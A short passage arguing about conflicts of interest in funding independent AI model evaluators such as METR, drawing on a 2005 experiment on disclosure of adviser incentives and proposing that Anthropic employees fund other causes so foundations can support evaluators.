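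Disclosure alone can make advice worse. In experiments that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. An evaluator should therefore publish the names of its large donors and also limit how much money it accepts from them.

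METR's supporters outside the AI industry include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Astralis Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. Such donors are the best source of money for groups that evaluate a company's models or campaign to regulate it, but there are few of them. Anthropic's employees could help by funding work where a conflict of interest matters less, such as malaria nets or training for young researchers. If they took on $50 million a year in grants that independent foundations now make for such work, those foundations could spend that money on evaluators instead.
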